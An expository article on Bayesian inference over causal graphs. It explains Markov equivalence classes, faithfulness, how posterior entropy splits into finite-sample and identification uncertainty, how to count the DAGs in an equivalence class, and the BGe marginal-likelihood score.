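# Bayesian inference over causal graphs: uncertainty from limited data and from non-identifiability

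## Causal graphs, equivalent graphs and Bayes' rule

Causal discovery is the task of working out from data which variables in a system cause which others, such as which genes regulate one another or whether a higher minimum wage changes unemployment. The result is usually a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Bayesian causal discovery gives every candidate graph a probability instead of picking one. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) points out that a data set may not single out one graph, both because the sample is finite and because some graphs predict exactly the same observations as others, so even an infinite sample could not distinguish them.

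### Equations, graphs and interventions

A directed graph has a node for each variable and arrows between some of the nodes. It is a directed acyclic graph (DAG) if following the arrows never leads from a node back to itself. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it. In a causal DAG, they are its direct causes.

The arrows get their meaning from a structural causal model, a set of equations with one equation per variable:

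$$X_j = f_j(X_{\mathrm{pa}(j)}, \varepsilon_j)$$

Here $X_{\mathrm{pa}(j)}$ are the parents of $X_j$, the function $f_j$ is the mechanism that turns their values into a value of $X_j$, and $\varepsilon_j$ is a noise term for everything else that affects $X_j$. The noise terms are independent of one another. The mechanism parameters $\theta$ are the numbers in the equations, such as slopes and noise variances.

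Squires and Uhler (2022) illustrate this in *Causal Structure Learning* with a family of mice. A genetic modification adds two grams to the weight of both the father and the mother, who are unrelated. Their offspring weighs the average of the two, plus noise, and the grand-offspring weighs the same as the offspring, plus noise. The graph has five arrows: from the modification to the father and to the mother, from both parents to the offspring, and from the offspring to the grand-offspring.

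Since each variable depends only on its parents and its own noise, the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_d) = \prod_{j=1}^{d} p(x_j \mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(j)})$$

An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others alone. Suppose a further genetic edit makes the offspring weigh exactly 15 grams. Its equation becomes "offspring = 15", a spike at 15 replaces the matching factor in the product, and the other four factors stay the same. The edit makes the grand-offspring lighter but doesn't change the parents' weights. If we instead observe that an unedited offspring weighs 15 grams, its low weight is evidence that its parents were light too. Because observing a variable gives us information about its causes and intervening on it does not, we need to know the directions of the arrows to predict what an intervention will do, even if we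 know the joint distribution perfectly.

(An intervention need not cut a variable off from its parents. An edit that takes ten grams off the offspring but leaves its weight dependent on theirs is a "soft" intervention; fixing the weight at 15 is a "perfect" one.)

### Graphs that observation cannot tell apart

Take three variables A, C and B, with C joined to both of the others and no arrow between A and B. There are four ways to point the two arrows. Three of them give these factorisations:

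- A→C→B: $p(a)\,p(c\mid a)\,p(b\mid c)$
- A←C→B: $p(c)\,p(a\mid c)\,p(b\mid c)$
- A←C←B: $p(b)\,p(c\mid b)\,p(a\mid c)$

Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, show that these are three ways of writing the same family of distributions. Since $p(a)\,p(c\mid a) = p(a,c) = p(c)\,p(a\mid c)$, the factors of the first graph determine those of the second, and the same step then gives those of the third. All three graphs imply that A and B are independent given C, so if we already know C, learning A does not help us predict B.

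The remaining graph, A→C←B, factorises as $p(a)\,p(b)\,p(c\mid a,b)$, and no such rewriting turns it into the others. Here C is a collider, meaning that two arrows point into it. A and B are independent if we ignore C, but generally dependent given C. Heckerman (2013), in *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks*, gives the example of a car whose battery and fuel supply both determine whether it starts. Knowing the state of the battery doesn't help predict whether there is fuel, but if the car won't start, learning that the tank is full makes a dead battery more likely.

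The three equivalent graphs disagree badly about interventions. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, uses a linear system with Gaussian noise to make the point, and it is easy to put numbers into it. Each row below is a complete structural causal model:

| Graph | Equations (noise variance in brackets) | Change in B when one raises A by 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A→C→B | A = noise (1); C = A + noise (1); B = C + noise (1) | 1 |
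| A←C→B | C = noise (2); A = ½C + noise (½); B = C + noise (1) | 0 |
| A←C←B | B = noise (3); C = ⅔B + noise (⅔); A = ½C + noise (½) | 0 |

In every row, A, C and B have variances 1, 2 and 3. The covariance is 1 between A and C, 1 between A and B, and 2 between C and B. These values fully determine a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, so the three models generate data with the same distribution, even though changing A affects B in only one of them.

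For larger graphs, a criterion called d-separation gives the implied independencies. Given a set of variables with known values, a path between two other variables is open if every non-collider on it is outside the set and every collider on it is in the set or has a descendant in the set. If no path is open, the graph implies that the two variables are independent given the known set. In the mouse example, two paths connect the father's weight to the mother's, one through the modification and one through the offspring. Knowing about the modification closes the first path, and the second is closed because the offspring is a collider. Also learning the grand-offspring's weight opens the second path, and the parents' weights become dependent.

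Two DAGs are Markov equivalent when they imply the same independencies, and a DAG's Markov equivalence class is the set of all DAGs equivalent to it. Verma and Pearl proved that two DAGs are equivalent exactly when they have the same adjacencies (pairs joined by an arrow in either direction) and the same colliders with non-adjacent parents, so equivalence can be checked without listing independencies. In a triangle, every pair is adjacent, so no collider counts, and all six acyclic ways of pointing the three arrows are equivalent.

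A completed partially directed acyclic graph (CPDAG) represents a whole equivalence class as one graph. Its construction starts with the adjacencies as undirected edges and adds the arrows of each collider whose two parents are not adjacent. It then adds any arrow whose reversal would create a new collider of this kind or a cycle, and leaves the other edges undirected. The CPDAG of the chain A→C→B is A — C — B, while that of A→C←B keeps both arrows.

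In the mouse family, the arrows from father and mother to the offspring keep their direction because they form a collider. The arrow from offspring to grand-offspring also keeps its direction, because reversing it would make the grand-offspring a third parent of the offspring and create new colliders. The two edges at the modification lose their arrowheads, and the class has three members. The independencies show that the parents' weights affect the offspring's, but not whether the modification changes weight or weight causes the modification. Any biologist could settle that with knowledge beyond the independencies.

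### Causal sufficiency and faithfulness

Inferring a class of causal graphs from independencies in data requires assumptions. Causal sufficiency is the assumption that no unmeasured variable is a common cause of two measured ones. If the experimenter did not record which mice were modified, the weights of two unrelated parents would be correlated without a recorded cause, and any DAG over the remaining four variables would need an arrow between father and mother to account for the correlation. Acyclicity is another assumption, which rules out feedback. Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025), in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, note that both assumptions may fail in applications.

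Faithfulness is the assumption that the distribution has no independencies beyond those the graph implies. The converse, that every independence the graph implies holds in the distribution, follows from accepting that a structural causal model describes the system, as Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) explain in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*. Faithfulness does not follow from this, and they regard it as untestable.

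A small variation on one of their examples shows what can go wrong. Let X, Y and Z obey

$$X = \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad Z = 2X - Y + \varepsilon_Z$$

with independent Gaussian noises of variance 1. The graph is a triangle: X causes Y, and both cause Z. Substituting for Y gives $Z = X - \varepsilon_Y + \varepsilon_Z$, so the covariance of Y and Z is 1 − 1 = 0. The direct effect of Y on Z cancels the association that runs through X. Y and Z are then independent, and since no other independence holds, the pattern is exactly that of the collider Y→X←Z. A method that trusts faithfulness will choose that graph, in which both arrows at X point the wrong way, and more data will only make the choice firmer.

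In linear Gaussian models, the parameter values that cancel exactly have measure zero, so a random draw has probability zero of producing them. Squires and Uhler add that one cannot distinguish a near cancellation from an exact one in a small sample, which makes the practical problem larger than the measure-zero argument suggests.

### Bayes' rule for graphs

Researchers in the field began assigning probabilities to graphs in the 1990s, in work on Bayesian networks, which are DAGs with a conditional distribution attached to each variable. The arrows in these networks need not represent causes. In *Learning Bayesian Networks*, Heckerman, Geiger and Chickering (1994, online 2013) scored a network by multiplying its prior probability by the probability it gives to the data, and argued that networks with the same independencies should get the same score. In 1995, Heckerman worked out which further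 assumptions allow the same scores to be used when the arrows do represent causes. *Being Bayesian about Network Structure* (Friedman and Koller, 2000, online 2013) computed the probability of a feature, such as a particular arrow, across all networks instead of looking for one good network.

For a data set $D$ and a graph $G$, Bayes' rule reads

$$p(G \mid D) \;\propto\; p(G)\int p(D \mid G, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid G)\, d\theta$$

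The left-hand side is the graph posterior, the probability of the graph given the data and the priors. On the right, $p(G)$ is the prior probability of the graph. Many analysts make it uniform, and others favour graphs with few arrows. Friedman and Koller observe that this term, unlike the rest of the formula, does not grow with the number of cases, which is why it has attracted little attention. This justifies neglecting the prior only when the data can distinguish between two graphs.

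The likelihood $p(D \mid G,\theta)$ is the probability of the data given one graph and one setting of its mechanism parameters. If no values are missing, it is the product of the earlier factorisation over all cases. The factor $p(\theta \mid G)$ is a prior on the parameters. It describes which slopes and noise variances are plausible before seeing data.

The integral is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data given the graph, averaged over the graph's parameters. Averaging keeps graphs with more arrows from always scoring higher. At its best parameter values, a graph with an unnecessary arrow can fit the data at least as well as the graph without it, but its prior also covers many values that fit worse, and these lower the average.

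The posterior probability of a graph equals the right-hand side divided by its sum over every possible graph. The probability of a single arrow is the total posterior probability of the graphs that contain it. *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?* (2026) notes that A→C→B, A←C→B and A←C←B get equal posterior probability if the prior is uniform and the marginal likelihood is the same for equivalent graphs. This holds for any sample size.

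With few data, many quite different graphs explain the sample about equally well, so Friedman and Koller call reporting only the best one "an arbitrary choice". Karimi Mamaghan, Tigas and colleagues (2024) argue in *Challenges and Considerations in the Evaluation of Bayesian Causal Discovery* that anyone planning the next experiment or estimating an effect needs all the graphs that are still plausible.

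### How many graphs there are

The trouble is the sum over every possible graph. Robinson found a recurrence for the number $a_n$ of DAGs on $n$ labelled variables, which the lecture notes *Equivalence in Bayesian Networks* give as

$$a_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (-1)^{i+1}\binom{n}{i}\, 2^{\,i(n-i)}\, a_{n-i}, \qquad a_0 = 1$$

Each term counts the ways to choose $i$ variables to have no parents, draw or omit an arrow from each of them to each of the other $n-i$, and put any DAG on those others. The alternating signs correct for counting a graph more than once. For three variables this gives 36 − 12 + 1 = 25.

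| Variables | DAGs | Markov equivalence classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 25 | 11 |
| 4 | 543 | 185 |
| 5 | 29,281 | 8,782 |
| 6 | 3,781,503 | 1,067,825 |
| 10 | about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |

The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists the DAG counts under *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes*. Gillispie and Perlman (2013) counted the Markov equivalence classes by computer in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*. Friedman and Koller say that listing every graph is feasible only up to four or five variables, and Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues call the exact posterior intractable above six.

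The 11 classes for three variables can be checked by hand. The empty graph is alone in its class, and so is each of the three colliders. The graphs with a single arrow form three classes, one for each pair of variables, and each class contains the two directions of the arrow. Each choice of middle variable gives a class of three like the one for A, C and B, and the six triangles form the last class.

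Summing over equivalence classes instead of DAGs barely shortens the sum. Gillispie and Perlman found that the ratio of classes to DAGs levels off near 0.267, so the average class has fewer than four members. *On the number and size of Markov equivalence classes* (2022), by Schmid and Sly, proves that the expected class size stays bounded for DAGs drawn uniformly at random.

That small average mostly reflects dense graphs, which make up almost all DAGs, but most researchers expect real causal systems to be sparse. Jahn and colleagues proved that for random DAGs with a fixed expected number of arrows per variable, the size of the typical equivalence class grows almost exponentially with the number of variables. Their argument uses pairs in which a variable without parents is the only parent of another. Reversing the arrow in such a pair gives an equivalent graph. A sparse graph contains many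 such pairs that share no variables. Their arrows can be reversed independently, so $k$ of these pairs give at least $2^k$ equivalent graphs.

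## Separating the two kinds of uncertainty in one posterior

*Generative Flow Networks* (2025) describes two practical risks of uncertainty about a causal graph. There may be too little data to find the right equivalence class, and an algorithm that does find it may still return an arbitrary member. Collecting more observations helps only with the first problem. A short calculation shows how much of the uncertainty is of each kind, which a list of graphs and their probabilities doesn't show.

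### Splitting the posterior and its entropy

Let $M$ be the Markov equivalence class of $G$. Since $G$ determines $M$, the probability of $G$ is also the joint probability of $G$ and $M$, and the product rule gives

$$p(G \mid D) = p(G, M \mid D) = p(M \mid D)\; p(G \mid M, D)$$

The first factor is the total probability of the class, and the second is the share of it that goes to $G$. By Bayes' rule, this share is

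$$p(G \mid M, D) = \frac{p(G)\,p(D \mid G)}{\sum_{G' \in M} p(G')\,p(D \mid G')}$$

If all graphs in an equivalence class have the same marginal likelihood, a property called score equivalence, then $p(D \mid G)$ cancels. The share of the class's posterior probability that belongs to $G$ is then the prior probability of $G$ divided by the prior probability of the class. This share doesn't depend on the data, so under a uniform prior over graphs, equivalent graphs stay equally probable however large the sample.

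Entropy measures in bits how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(G \mid D) = -\sum_G p(G \mid D)\,\log_2 p(G \mid D)$$

It is 0 when one graph has all the probability and $\log_2 k$ when $k$ graphs share it equally. Taking the logarithm of the product above and averaging over the posterior turns the two factors into two terms:

$$H(G \mid D) = H(M \mid D) + H(G \mid M, D)$$

The first term is finite-sample uncertainty, the doubt about which class is right. The second is identification uncertainty, the doubt about which member of the class is right. To compute it, one takes the entropy inside each class and averages these entropies, weighting each class by its posterior probability. (Everything here refers to the posterior for one particular data set. Many texts use the same symbols for an average over data sets, and the difference will matter shortly.)

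Here is a posterior for the three variables A, C and B:

| Equivalence class | Probability of the class | Probability of each member | Entropy inside the class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A→C←B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| A→C→B, A←C→B, A←C←B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.58 |
| No arrows | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The two terms are

$$H(M \mid D) = -0.6\log_2 0.6 - 0.3\log_2 0.3 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 1.30$$

$$H(G \mid M, D) = 0.3 \times \log_2 3 \approx 0.48$$

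The total is about 1.77 bits, and nearly three quarters of it would go away with enough observational data.

The 0.48 bits are an average over the possible classes. If further data confirm the collider or the empty graph, no uncertainty remains, but if they confirm the class of three, 1.58 bits remain. The arrow A→C now has probability 0.7, with 0.6 from the collider and 0.1 from one chain. This probability will move to 1 if the data confirm the collider and to 0 if they confirm the empty graph. If they confirm the class of three, it will move to one third and stay there.

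### Why more data can raise the total

Suppose the posterior for two variables puts 0.9 on "no edge" and 0.05 on each direction of an arrow. Its entropy is about 0.57 bits, of which 0.47 come from uncertainty about the equivalence class and 0.10 from uncertainty about the direction. If more data then remove all doubt that the variables are connected, the first term falls to 0, but the second rises to 1 bit because the two directions are still equally probable. The total entropy therefore rises from about 0.57 bits to 1 bit.

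The analyst has learned that there is an arrow, and the remaining uncertainty is about its direction, which hardly mattered before. This is not an error, but it makes total entropy a poor guide to when to stop collecting data.

On average, more data cannot raise the entropy. According to the posterior in this example, there is a 0.9 chance of ending at 0 bits and a 0.1 chance of ending at 1 bit, so the expected final entropy is 0.1. Zemplenyi and Miller (2021), in *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure*, prove a general version. Let $\theta$ be the unknown object and $f(\theta)$ a feature of it with finitely many possible values. Suppose that the distribution of the data determines $f(\theta)$, and that the data carry no further information about $\theta$ once $f(\theta)$ is known. Then the expected entropy after $N$ cases satisfies

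$$H(\theta \mid X_{1:N}) \;\to\; H(\theta) - H(f(\theta)) \quad \text{as } N \to \infty$$

Their analogy is a game of Twenty Questions with noisy answers. Repeatedly asking "Is it alive?" eventually settles whether the object is alive, but doesn't help tell a cat from a dog. For graphs and observational data, $f$ is the equivalence class.

The formula makes it possible to say before any data arrive how much they could teach. With a uniform prior on the 25 DAGs over three variables, the initial entropy is $\log_2 25 \approx 4.64$ bits. Six of these DAGs are in classes of two, nine in classes of three and six in a class of six, so the expected remainder is

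$$\tfrac{6}{25}\log_2 2 + \tfrac{9}{25}\log_2 3 + \tfrac{6}{25}\log_2 6 \approx 1.43$$

So an unlimited observational sample removes about 3.2 of the 4.6 bits on average.

### The part of a prior that data never revise

Econometricians faced the same problem in models where different parameter values produce the same distribution of data. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, pointed out that a Bayesian analysis of such a model is always possible if the prior is a proper probability distribution, but that for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior.

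In *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020) distinguish the structural parameter $\theta$, which describes how the system works, from the reduced-form parameter $\phi$, which describes the distribution of the data. Each $\theta$ determines one $\phi$, but many values of $\theta$ may give the same $\phi$. In a linear Gaussian causal model with mean zero, $\theta$ consists of the graph, the slopes and the noise variances, and $\phi$ is the covariance matrix. The three models tabulated in the previous section are three values of $\theta$ with the same $\phi$.

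The likelihood depends on $\theta$ only through $\phi$. It follows that for any set $A$ of structural parameters and data $Y$,

$$\pi_{\theta \mid Y}(A) = \int \pi_{\theta \mid \phi}(A)\; d\pi_{\phi \mid Y}(\phi)$$

The prior consists of a prior on $\phi$ and a prior on $\theta$ given $\phi$. Bayes' rule updates the first to the posterior $\pi_{\phi \mid Y}$ but leaves the second, $\pi_{\theta\mid\phi}$, unchanged, and Giacomini and Kitagawa call this second part unrevisable. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (Jiang, 2018) summarises earlier results showing that the posterior of $\phi$ usually narrows to a bell curve around the true value as the sample grows. The remaining uncertainty then comes from the analyst's prior on the structures that fit.

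An analyst can choose this part of the prior without noticing. Some algorithms put a uniform prior on the orderings of the variables, with causes before effects, instead of on the graphs. Zemplenyi and Miller note that this prior gives A←C→B more probability than A→C→B, because the fork is compatible with two orderings (C, A, B and C, B, A) and the chain with only one. If nothing else distinguishes the graphs, the fork gets half of the class's probability and each chain a quarter. Observational data cannot correct this, however much is collected. In a study of monetary policy, Giacomini and Kitagawa found that when the only assumptions were about the signs of certain effects, the part of the prior that data cannot revise largely determined the standard Bayesian results. They propose letting that part vary freely and reporting lower and upper probabilities.

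The data never change the prior on graphs given $\phi$, but they can change the prior on graphs given the class, because a class contains many values of $\phi$. Suppose X and Y are connected, only two distributions $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are possible, and either direction of the arrow can produce both. Each direction has prior probability ½. The prior on parameters gives $\phi_1$ probability 0.8 if X causes Y, but 0.5 if Y causes X. If infinite data show that the distribution is $\phi_1$, the probability of X→Y becomes 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.62. If they show that it is $\phi_2$, the probability becomes 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29.

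*The relative value of interventional and observational samples* (2026) finds that in linear Gaussian models, the posterior probability of one of two observationally indistinguishable graphs need not converge to ½. The preference for one graph comes entirely from how the analyst spread the parameter priors, although it looks like evidence from the data about direction. Ni warns that this can happen unintentionally, even from giving every graph's parameters the same prior. Score equivalence rules it out. Without score equivalence, the entropy identity still holds, but the prior over graphs alone no longer fixes the second term, which can change as data arrive.

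### The boundary depends on the model and the data

Whether more data can remove an uncertainty depends on what the analyst assumes. Ni defines a causal target, such as a graph or an effect, as identified if all models in the assumed collection that produce the same observed distribution agree on it. Stronger assumptions that shrink the collection can therefore identify an arrow that was ambiguous before.

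In a linear Gaussian model of X and Y where both noise variances are known to be 1, the variable with the larger variance is the effect. If X causes Y with slope $b$, then X has variance 1 and Y has variance $1 + b^2$, and these are swapped if Y causes X. When the noise variances are unknown, either direction can produce any pair of variances and any correlation, so the variances no longer show which variable is the effect. *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning* (2025) works through both cases for a small model. Making the noise variances unknown makes the model non-identifiable, and suitable parameter priors then give the equivalent graphs equal posterior probability.

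The second entropy term measures identification uncertainty only if $M$ is the set of graphs that the assumed model cannot distinguish. In an unrestricted linear Gaussian model, that set is the Markov equivalence class. Ni notes that if some noises are Gaussian and others are not, the right class can be smaller than the Markov equivalence class and still contain several DAGs. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) points out that in Bayesian inference without identifiability, some uncertainty generally remains even with infinite data, unless the prior restricts the models enough to remove it. Any conclusion about causal direction is then only as well justified as that restriction.

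The kind of data matters too. *Position* (McCormick, 2026) uses Mendel's peas as an example. Crossing hybrid plants with one another gives round-yellow, round-green, wrinkled-yellow and wrinkled-green offspring in the ratio 9:3:3:1, as Mendel's rules of inheritance predict. A rival theory, in which two weighted coins decide shape and colour, predicts the same ratio if each coin gives the dominant trait three quarters of the time regardless of the parents. Growing a million more peas from the same cross would not help choose between the theories. Crossing a hybrid with a wrinkled-green plant would help, because Mendel's rules then predict equal numbers of the four types, while the coin theory still predicts 9:3:3:1.

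For causal graphs, an intervention serves the same purpose as the second cross. Setting X from outside and checking whether Y changes distinguishes X→Y from Y→X, so "more data of the same kind" has to mean more draws from the same system under the same conditions.

The two kinds of uncertainty are sharply separated only in infinite samples. Ni points out that near-Gaussian noise may make an arrow's direction identifiable in principle, while the evidence for it is too weak to detect in any sample one could collect. Uncertainty about that direction is finite-sample uncertainty by definition, but the analyst may be unable to remove it.

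### Why faithfulness is needed

So far it has seemed that infinite data single out one equivalence class. But they determine only the distribution, and graphs outside the class may be able to produce that distribution as well. Take the Gaussian distribution from the previous section, in which A, C and B have variances 1, 2 and 3 and the chain A→C→B is one possible source. This system produces it too:

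$$A = \varepsilon_A, \qquad B = A + \varepsilon_B, \qquad C = \tfrac12 A + \tfrac12 B + \varepsilon_C$$

with noise variances 1, 2 and ½. The covariance is again 1 between A and C, 1 between A and B, and 2 between C and B. The graph is a triangle, and all its arrows have non-zero slopes. A and B are independent given C, although A causes B directly, because the association that comes from conditioning on the collider C exactly cancels the direct effect.

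Every distribution that a sparse DAG can produce can also come from some denser DAG in which effects cancel or a slope is zero. Without faithfulness, the triangle would therefore remain a possible explanation however much data we collected. Uncertainty between the triangle and the chain is uncertainty between equivalence classes, so it belongs to the first entropy term. Calling that term removable assumes that something rules out the triangle.

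In a Bayesian analysis, the parameter prior usually does this. If it spreads the triangle's slopes over a continuous range, exact cancellation has probability zero. Nearly all of the triangle's parameter values then predict a dependence that isn't there, so its marginal likelihood falls relative to that of a graph without the dependence as data accumulate. The limit theorems in the next section make this precise. But an analyst who has reason to expect cancellation, for example in a body that regulates its own temperature, might give exact cancellation a positive prior probability. The triangle would then remain a candidate however large the sample.

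### Why "epistemic versus aleatoric" is a different distinction

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, common in machine learning, doesn't separate our two entropy terms. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcomes, and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. In a structural causal model, the noise terms are the aleatoric part, so someone who knew the graph and all the parameters of the mouse family still couldn't predict the next offspring's exact weight. Both entropy terms measure doubt about the graph, which is entirely epistemic.

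Many authors define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that this definition contradicts the field's usual measure, the mutual information between the unknown and the quantity to be predicted. The proof uses a hidden fair coin flip. All the training data come from location 0, where the labels are random and independent of the coin. At location 1, the label equals the result of the flip. By the usual measure, the uncertainty about the label at location 1 is one bit and wholly epistemic. Training data from location 0 never reduce it, although a single observation at location 1 would remove it.

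Young therefore distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, "sample-reducible" epistemic uncertainty, and "mechanism-reducible" epistemic uncertainty, where "mechanism" means the method of data collection. Finite-sample uncertainty about a graph is sample-reducible. Identification uncertainty is mechanism-reducible if a suitable experiment is possible, but many systems don't allow one. McCormick calls a closely related kind of doubt "structural identification uncertainty" and argues that a single epistemic score can mislead people into thinking they need more data or better estimates.

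Epistemic uncertainty is often scored by the disagreement among several separately trained neural networks. Young shows that this disagreement can fall to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays the same, because consistent training drives all the networks to the same predictions. In one experiment, the disagreement shrank about a thousandfold while the true value stayed constant. Agreement between networks is therefore weak evidence that the data are sufficient to answer a causal question.

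If two models produce the same data but give different answers to a causal question, a method that commits to a single answer using only those data will give each answer as often under one model as under the other. It will therefore be right at most half the time under at least one of them. McCormick proves this bound for any sample size, and it applies directly to an algorithm that reports one DAG from a class of two.

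### How large the classes are

If the prior is uniform within each class, the identification uncertainty is the posterior average of $\log_2 |M|$, where $|M|$ is the number of DAGs in the class. The largest class on $n$ variables contains all the fully connected DAGs, one for each of the $n!$ orderings. For ten variables, this class has about 3.6 million graphs, or 21.8 bits of uncertainty that observational data would not reduce.

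Such classes are rare among DAGs drawn uniformly at random. As the previous section reported, the average class has fewer than four members. For a uniform prior on DAGs, the more relevant average is over graphs, which counts each class once per member. With three variables, this gives 3.16 instead of 2.27. *On the number and size of Markov equivalence classes* proves that this average stays bounded as variables are added, and that the probability of a class larger than $t$ falls faster than any power of $t$. About one DAG in 13.65 is alone in its class, so observational data could identify it completely.

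For sparse graphs, whose classes are much larger, Jahn and colleagues give an explicit bound. They draw a random DAG by including each possible arrow with probability $p$ and starting again if there is a cycle. At $p = ½$ this is the uniform distribution. For $p$ between $6/n$ and values well below $1/\log n$, they prove that with high probability

$$|M| \;\geq\; 2^{\,c\,(1/p)/\log^2(1/p)}$$

for some constant $c > 0$. When each variable has a fixed number of neighbours on average, $1/p$ is proportional to $n$, hence the almost exponential growth reported earlier.

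This result implies little about a network of fifty genes, because the constant in the proof is so small that it guarantees one independently reversible arrow only with millions of variables. It does establish how the equivalence classes grow. Dropping the assumption of causal sufficiency or acyclicity also enlarges the classes. For uniformly random graphs that allow hidden common causes, the expected class size is at least exponential in $n^2$, and equivalent graphs need not have the same adjacencies. For graphs that allow feedback, the expected class size is at least exponential in $n$.

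### Counting the members of a class

One can count the graphs in such a class without listing them all, which would be infeasible. The method starts from the CPDAG and deletes all its directed edges. This leaves undirected connected components, and one can orient each component independently of the others, provided that no cycle and no new collider with non-adjacent parents appears. The size of the class is the product of the numbers of ways to orient the components.

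*Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Counting and Sampling Markov Equivalent DAGs with Applications* (Wienöbst, Bannach and Liśkiewicz, 2023) gives an example with six variables. The only directed edges are 4→5←6, and the undirected components are 4 — 1 — 2 and 3 — 6. The first component has three valid orientations, because the fourth, 4→1←2, would create a new collider. The second has two, so the Markov equivalence class has 3 × 2 = 6 members.

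A component that is a tree with $k$ variables has $k$ orientations, one for each choice of root, because every arrow must point away from the root. If all $k$ variables are adjacent to one another, there are $k!$ orientations. Counting is harder between these extremes, where groups of mutually adjacent variables overlap. Earlier algorithms could take time proportional to $2^n n^4$ on such components. Wienöbst and colleagues found a recursion over the overlapping groups that needs only about $n^4$ steps. After a similar amount of preparation, their method also draws members of the class uniformly at random.

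This makes the second entropy term easy to estimate from a sample of posterior graphs. For each sampled DAG, one constructs the CPDAG, counts the DAGs in its equivalence class and takes the logarithm of that count. The estimate is the average of these logarithms. The sample need not contain every member of any class. The prior must be uniform within each class, which holds for any prior that depends only on the number of arrows, since equivalent DAGs have the same number.

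Background knowledge can make the graphs harder to count. If a biologist already knows the directions of some arrows, fewer graphs remain, but Wienöbst and colleagues prove that counting them is #P-hard in general. A fast algorithm would therefore also give fast algorithms for a large family of counting problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

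## Scoring a graph, and what the posterior becomes with infinite data

The calculations so far took the marginal likelihood of each graph as given. It is an integral over every slope and noise variance in the graph, and for most priors it has no exact formula. The standard priors give an exact formula, and they assign all equivalent graphs the same marginal likelihood. With other priors, the posterior can favor one equivalent graph over another even with infinite observational data.

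### One factor per variable

Suppose no values are missing and the parameter prior meets two conditions. The first, global parameter independence, is that the parameters of different mechanisms are independent before any data arrive. The second, modularity, is that a variable with the same parents in two graphs has the same parameter prior in both. The integral then separates into one integral per variable, so the marginal likelihood is a product of local factors, each involving only one variable and its parents.

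Adding or removing an arrow changes one factor of the score, and reversing an arrow changes two, so a program that moves from graph to graph can save a great deal of computation by reusing the others. Kuipers, Moffa and Heckerman (2014) point out in *Addendum on the scoring of Gaussian directed acyclic graphical models* that some sampling methods would be impossible without this property.

Geiger and Heckerman (2021), in *Parameter Priors for Directed Acyclic Graphical Models*, a corrected version of a paper from 2002, derive the factors from a single reference model. The reference is a complete DAG, one with an arrow between every pair of variables, which implies no independencies. Let $p(D_Y)$ be the marginal likelihood that this model gives to the data on a set of variables $Y$. Then any graph $G$ has

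$$p(D \mid G) = \prod_{j=1}^{d} \frac{p(D_{\mathrm{pa}(j)\cup\{j\}})}{p(D_{\mathrm{pa}(j)})}$$

Each factor is the probability of one variable's data given the data on its parents. For the chain A→C→B, the product is

$$p(D_A)\cdot\frac{p(D_{AC})}{p(D_A)}\cdot\frac{p(D_{BC})}{p(D_C)} = \frac{p(D_{AC})\,p(D_{BC})}{p(D_C)}$$

The fork A←C→B and the reversed chain give the same expression. The collider A→C←B gives $p(D_A)\,p(D_B)\,p(D_{ABC})/p(D_{AB})$, which is generally different.

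The same cancellation works for graphs of any size. An arrow $i \to j$ is "covered" if $i$ has parents $\pi$ and $j$ has parents $\pi\cup\{i\}$. The factors for $i$ and $j$ then multiply to $p(D_{\pi\cup\{i,j\}})/p(D_\pi)$, and reversing the arrow changes neither this product nor any other factor. Chickering proved in 1995 that one can turn any DAG into any equivalent DAG by reversing covered arrows one at a time, so the formula is score equivalent.

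### The BGe score for linear Gaussian models

For Gaussian variables the reference model is a multivariate normal distribution with unknown mean and covariance matrix. The Bayesian Gaussian equivalent (BGe) score puts a normal-Wishart prior on the mean and on the inverse of the covariance matrix. The analyst supplies a guess $\nu$ of the mean, a matrix $T$ that encodes a guess of the covariances, and two numbers, $\alpha_\mu$ and $\alpha_w$, that act as the number of cases each guess is worth. With $n$ cases and $d$ variables in all, a set $Y$ of $l$ variables has

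$$p(D_Y) = \left(\frac{\alpha_\mu}{n+\alpha_\mu}\right)^{l/2} \frac{\Gamma_l\!\left(\frac{n+\alpha_w-d+l}{2}\right)}{\pi^{ln/2}\,\Gamma_l\!\left(\frac{\alpha_w-d+l}{2}\right)}\; \frac{|T_{YY}|^{(\alpha_w-d+l)/2}}{|R_{YY}|^{(n+\alpha_w-d+l)/2}}$$

$$R = T + S + \frac{n\,\alpha_\mu}{n+\alpha_\mu}(\nu-\bar x)(\nu-\bar x)^{\top}$$

Here $\bar x$ is the sample mean, and $S$ contains the sums of squares and cross-products of the deviations from it. The subscript $YY$ selects the rows and columns for $Y$, and vertical bars denote a determinant. $\Gamma_l$ is the multivariate gamma function, a product of $l$ ordinary gamma functions and a power of $\pi$.

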